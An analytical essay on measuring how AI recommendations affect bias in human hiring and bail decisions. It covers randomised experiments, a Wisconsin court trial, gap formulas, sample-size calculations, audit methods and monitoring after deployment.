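Across each row, reviewers respond to the name itself by selecting women 3 points less often than men, whatever the advice. Down each column, a recommendation to interview raises an applicant's chances by 40 points compared with a recommendation not to. The model affects neither number, because the researchers assigned the advice at random. Its bias would affect selection only through how often it would recommend each group.

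The no-advice row shows what reviewers do without the model. If the gap were 3 points there and zero in the other rows, advice would be reducing the reviewers' own bias. If it were zero there and 3 points in the other rows, reviewers would be applying the advice unequally. Without that row, researchers could not tell whether advice created a bias or left an existing one unchanged.

The files should include many borderline candidates. *Audits as Evidence* (2019) points out that an employer that discriminates may still treat all the invented applicants in an audit the same, because it would not have called any of them back under any name.

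The 2024 field experiment by Avery and colleagues comes close to this design. They had technology workers rate applicants and randomly showed the workers first names, first names with an AI score, or neither. On a 100-point scale, men's average rating was 2.9 points higher than women's when workers saw only names, 1.1 points higher when they saw names and scores, and almost the same when they saw neither. No group saw scores without names, so the experiment can't show how the scores would have changed ratings if the workers hadn't known the applicants' gender.

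The evidence that scores narrowed the average gap is also weaker than those figures suggest. After adjustment for applicants' backgrounds, the gap was 2.6 points smaller with scores, but the standard error of that change works out at about 2.1, so the change could be due to chance. The change was clearer among the highest ratings, where the gap moved by 6.6 points in women's favour.

### Randomised advice in a Wisconsin court

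In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release someone on a signed promise to return or to require cash bail. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of giving the judge risk scores and a recommendation. Court staff calculated these for every case but showed them to the judge only when the case number was even. A clerk numbered cases in order of arrival and nobody else could see the pending numbers, so lawyers could not influence whether the judge received the scores and recommendation.

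Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, report the recommendations and decisions in 1,891 of these cases. From their counts, the judge required cash bail this often:

| Recommendation | Not shown to the judge (%) | Shown to the judge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 43.3 | 51.6 |
| Signed promise | 14.9 | 11.4 |
| Difference (points) | 28.5 | 40.2 |

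When the judge saw the software's recommendation, cash bail was 40 points more likely in cases where the software recommended it than in cases where it didn't (right-hand column). The difference was 28 points when the judge didn't see the recommendation, because the judge and the software were responding to many of the same facts. Showing the recommendation added only about 12 points, so the 40-point difference overstates its effect. An employer that compares how often recruiters pick recommended and unrecommended candidates will overstate the model's influence for the same reason.

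Comparing overall rates would have missed even this effect. The judge released 705 people on a signed promise in each half of the trial, because the advice made some decisions harsher and others more lenient, and the changes offset each other.

The software doesn't use gender, so a name swap would not change its recommendations. Yet the judge required cash bail from men more often than from women, by 5.5 percentage points without the software's advice and by 12 points with it. The increase could be due to chance, and Imai and colleagues treat it as only suggestive. They found that the advice had little effect on racial differences.

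The full trial shows why researchers should follow cases to the end. Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) report in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* that among people with a risk score of 5 out of 6, the advice reduced release on a signed promise from 58 to 45 per cent. But it had no significant effect on new offences, missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness. They suspect that the scores predicted behaviour poorly and that bail deterred few people. Similarly, a biased shortlist might not change who is hired if the candidates it left out would have failed the interview anyway.

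*Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, concludes that AI tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. Some online workers in the hiring experiments followed recommendations much more closely, so an employer needs to measure the effect on its own reviewers.

### A formula for the final gap

If reviewers respond to advice in the same way for both groups, the final gap has two parts:

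final gap = recommendation gap × effect of being recommended + direct effect of the name on the reviewer

Suppose a model recommends 50 per cent of men and 48 per cent of women, a recommendation raises an applicant's chances by 40 points, and reviewers don't respond to names themselves:

2 points × 0.40 + 0 = 0.8 points

With the reviewers in the table above, who also select women 3 points less often, the final gap would be 3.8 points. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) explains a related distinction by the economists Bohren, Hull and Imas between direct discrimination at one stage and systemic discrimination carried over from earlier stages.

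Researchers can also try to divide a gap using records alone, but that requires stronger assumptions. *Decomposing Discrimination* (2026) estimates that 6.1 points of a 7.9-point racial gap in mortgage denials arise through financial variables such as debts and credit scores, and that 1.9 points are a direct effect of race. The paper also calculates that a moderately strong unrecorded factor linked to both race and denial could account for the 1.9 points, a problem that randomly assigning names avoids.

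The formula can fail even when each part is accurate. The effect of being recommended is an average over all the test files, but the model's bias affects only applicants whose recommendation depends on their name. These are often borderline cases, where reviewers may rely more on advice. If the effect for these applicants is 60 points, the same two-point recommendation gap produces a final gap of 1.2 points.

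Reviewers may also follow advice more readily for one group. Suppose they select 20 per cent of unrecommended applicants from either group, 60 per cent of recommended men and 55 per cent of recommended women. Being recommended is then worth 40 points to a man but only 35 to a woman:

- men: 0.50 × 60 + 0.50 × 20 = 40.0 per cent selected
- women: 0.48 × 55 + 0.52 × 20 = 36.8 per cent selected

The gap is 3.2 points, four times what the simple formula predicts, even though reviewers might treat men and women identically without advice. The model's recommendation gap accounts for 0.8 points. The other 2.4 points come from the 5-point difference in how much a recommendation helps men and women, multiplied by the 48 per cent of women who receive one.

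When the number of interviews is fixed, the value of a recommendation depends on how many other candidates have one. If a recruiter has five interviews to give and chooses only from recommended candidates, a recommendation raises a candidate's chance of an interview by an average of 50 percentage points when the model recommends ten people, but by only 25 when it recommends twenty. An experiment that changes the advice for one applicant at a time therefore can't predict what happens when the employer changes the model for everyone.

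Feedback can change the gap over time. Software trained on candidates' replies to recruiters, as Jobindex's was, gets no replies from people recruiters never contact, so it may learn less about a group that recruiters pass over. The formula describes only one round of decisions and leaves out any effect on the next model or on who applies.

### How many decisions are enough?

Researchers usually choose a sample that gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of a given size, while limiting the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent when there is no gap. Those two choices correspond to 0.84 and 1.96 standard errors:

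(1.96 + 0.84)² ≈ 7.85

In a name-swap audit of a model, only the discordant pairs affect the gap. They made up 5.8 per cent of GPT-3.5-turbo's pairs in the phone-screen audit by Gao and colleagues. For a gap of two percentage points:

pairs needed ≈ 7.85 × 0.058 ÷ 0.02² ≈ 1,100

A reviewer who saw the same file twice would probably notice, so an experiment with people usually compares separate decisions. If reviewers select about half of the applicants, each decision has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. There are two arms, one for each name:

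decisions per arm ≈ 7.85 × (0.25 + 0.25) ÷ 0.02² ≈ 9,800

For the 0.8-point gap that the formula predicts:

decisions per arm ≈ 7.85 × (0.25 + 0.25) ÷ 0.008² ≈ 61,000

That is about 122,000 decisions in all. Halving the gap quadruples the number needed, because the formula divides by the gap squared.

Few employers could run an experiment of that size, but they can measure the parts of the formula separately. With about 650 decisions for each kind of advice, they could estimate a 40-point effect to within 5 points. Model answers cost little to collect, and Gao and colleagues used 24,024 pairs to estimate GPT-3.5-turbo's gap at between 1.8 and 2.4 points. Multiplying the two ranges would put the model's contribution to the final gap at roughly 0.6 to 1.1 points. This method requires over 100,000 fewer human decisions, but it works only if reviewers respond to advice equally for both groups.

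Checking that assumption also takes a large sample. To detect a two-point difference in the name gap with and without advice, researchers need about 19,600 decisions for each of the four combinations of name and advice, or about 78,000 in total.

These numbers assume that every decision is independent. Decisions by the same reviewer tend to be alike, because some reviewers are stricter than others. If each reviewer works in only one arm, the sample has to grow by a factor of:

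1 + (files per reviewer − 1) × correlation between one reviewer's decisions

If each reviewer judges 50 files and the correlation between decisions by the same reviewer is 0.05, the required sample grows by a factor of 3.45, from 9,800 decisions per arm to about 34,000. Researchers can avoid much of this increase by giving every reviewer files under both kinds of name, so that a strict reviewer lowers both groups' rates.

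Advice is harder to vary within one reviewer's work. In Kuhl and Bush's experiment, biased advice kept affecting choices after the advice stopped, so a reviewer who sees advice on some files may judge the others differently. A better design would keep each reviewer in one advice condition and vary the names across files.

### Replay, silent trials, live randomisation and outcome tests

No single method covers the whole pipeline. In a replay, researchers run old applications through the model again. In a silent trial, the model scores new applications but nobody sees the results. In live randomisation, researchers show the model's advice in some real cases and withhold it in others. An outcome test compares how the people selected from each group later perform.

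| Method | What it can identify | Cost | Ethical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | The model's response to changed names, instructions or versions | Low if the employer kept full records | Reuses applicants' personal data |
| Silent trial | Whom the model would select now, and where it disagrees with reviewers | Low, but takes time to collect cases | Changes no decisions, but may reveal a disparity the employer then has to address |
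| Live randomisation | The effect of advice on real decisions | High | Exposes real applicants to advice that may be biased |
| Outcome test | Signs that one group faced a stricter standard | Often years of follow-up | Finds the harm only after it has happened |

Ben-Michael and colleagues used a replay of the Dane County cases to test a large language model that no judge had used. They concluded that replacing the judge with the model would lead to worse decisions. They could calculate only a range for the difference, because nobody knows how people who had to post cash bail would have behaved if released on a promise. A replay of hiring records has the same limit, because an employer never sees how rejected applicants would have performed.

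Live randomisation would have let Kaya and Bogers separate the effect of Jobindex's recommendations from differences between jobs. But it would be unfair to put a false name on a real application and let the decision stand, or to show reviewers advice known to be biased about a real applicant. The full factorial experiment should therefore use old or invented files and professional reviewers whose choices affect nobody. Those reviewers may take more care than they would at work, so it is useful to check the results against a live comparison of decisions made with and without advice.

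Outcome tests are easy to misread. Suppose a lender approves everyone with at least a 90 per cent chance of repaying. Strong applicants repay 99 per cent of the time, and those just above the cutoff repay 91 per cent. If three-quarters of the approved applicants in group A are strong, but only a quarter of those in group B are, the groups' average repayment rates will be 97 and 93 per cent. The lender appears to have been more lenient with group B, although it applied the same rule to everyone. A fair comparison would include only applicants near the cutoff, who are hard to identify from records.

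Combining outcomes with randomised advice solves part of this problem. Suppose a lender randomly divides 2,000 applicants from one group into two halves. Loan officers approve 700 people who go on to repay in the half where they get no advice, and 680 in the half where they do. Both halves should contain about the same number of people who would repay if approved, so the advice has caused officers to refuse about 20 more of them. Ben-Michael and colleagues show that this comparison works even though nobody knows how many of the rejected applicants would have repaid. A lender could repeat the calculation for each group to see where the advice makes officers refuse more creditworthy applicants. The method assumes that advice affects repayment only through the approval decision, so it would fail if the advice also changed the interest rate.

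### Two proposals from August 2026

Two recent papers propose ways to automate audits of applicant-tracking systems, the software employers use to sort applications. Both methods change details of an application and check whether the software's output changes, but neither includes a human reviewer.

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* tests decisions the software has already made. It replaces an applicant's protected traits and their known proxies with those of an advantaged group, scores the application again and flags the decision if it changes. This gives the employer a list of cases to review, which an impact ratio can't provide. In a test on census records, reviewing the 5 per cent of decisions with the largest score changes would find 55 per cent of the people harmed.

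The paper counts someone as harmed if the software would have advanced them after the replacement. The 55 per cent therefore measures how well the size of the score change predicts a changed decision, not how well the method finds discrimination established in some other way. The software has already calculated both decisions for everyone, so it could list every harmed person. Such cases make up only 0.9 per cent of decisions.

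Another 7.1 per cent changed from acceptance to rejection. Reversing every flagged decision would therefore reject about eight people for each one it advanced, and the impact ratio for women would still be only 0.45. The paper sensibly recommends human review instead of automatic correction.

*Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses language models to write neutral test résumés, some suited to the job and some not, then adds details such as gender, age, distance from work and disability. Most of the team works for the staffing company ManpowerGroup. Including unsuitable candidates is a good idea because it can reveal unfair promotion as well as unfair rejection. In an example with five jobs and 100 candidates, none of the 90 checks failed and four were borderline.

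Those passes are less reassuring because the system compares each version of a résumé only with other résumés changed in the same way. If the software took ten points from every woman, the women would keep the same order among themselves, and just as many would make their shortlist. The checks on rankings and shortlists would miss this penalty, though the separate check on average scores would catch it.

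The paper's "impact ratio" is actually the overlap between two shortlists. A value of 0.84 means 84 per cent of the people on the neutral shortlist stayed on it after the change. Random reshuffling would lower that figure without disadvantaging any group. The four-fifths rule compares selection rates, which are equal here by design. Measuring a real impact ratio would require the system to rank the different versions in one pool.

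Each version also changes several traits at once. One describes an older woman with a disability, so the test can't show which trait changed her ranking. Yashwant and colleagues ran the example only once and acknowledge that employers would need repeated trials and monitoring of real applicants before relying on the results.

### Monitoring after deployment

An employer should keep a fixed set of name-swapped files and rerun it whenever the model or its instructions change. The employer should also rerun it on a regular schedule, because a provider can replace a model without changing its name, as Google did in October 2026. The set should include files near the current cut-off and at least one planted disparity, to check that the test still detects it.

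To detect a change in applicants or reviewers, the employer has to track each group's selection rate at every stage and how often reviewers override the same advice for each group. Rerunning test files won't detect these changes. Small employers will need time to collect enough data for a clear result. If 500 people from each group apply every month and the employer selects a tenth of them, detecting a gap of two percentage points in selection rates takes about 3,500 applicants per group, or seven months of data.

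Checking more often produces more false alarms. With a separate test each month at the 5 per cent level, an employer with no disparity would still have a 46 per cent chance of at least one alarm in a year. The employer can use a stricter threshold for the monthly checks and keep the 5 per cent level for a single annual test.

The employer also needs to keep some decisions free of the model's advice as a baseline for measuring its effect. Withholding advice on a few random files may not be enough, because reviewers could carry over habits from the files where they see it. Instead, a small, rotating group of reviewers could work without advice for several weeks at a time.
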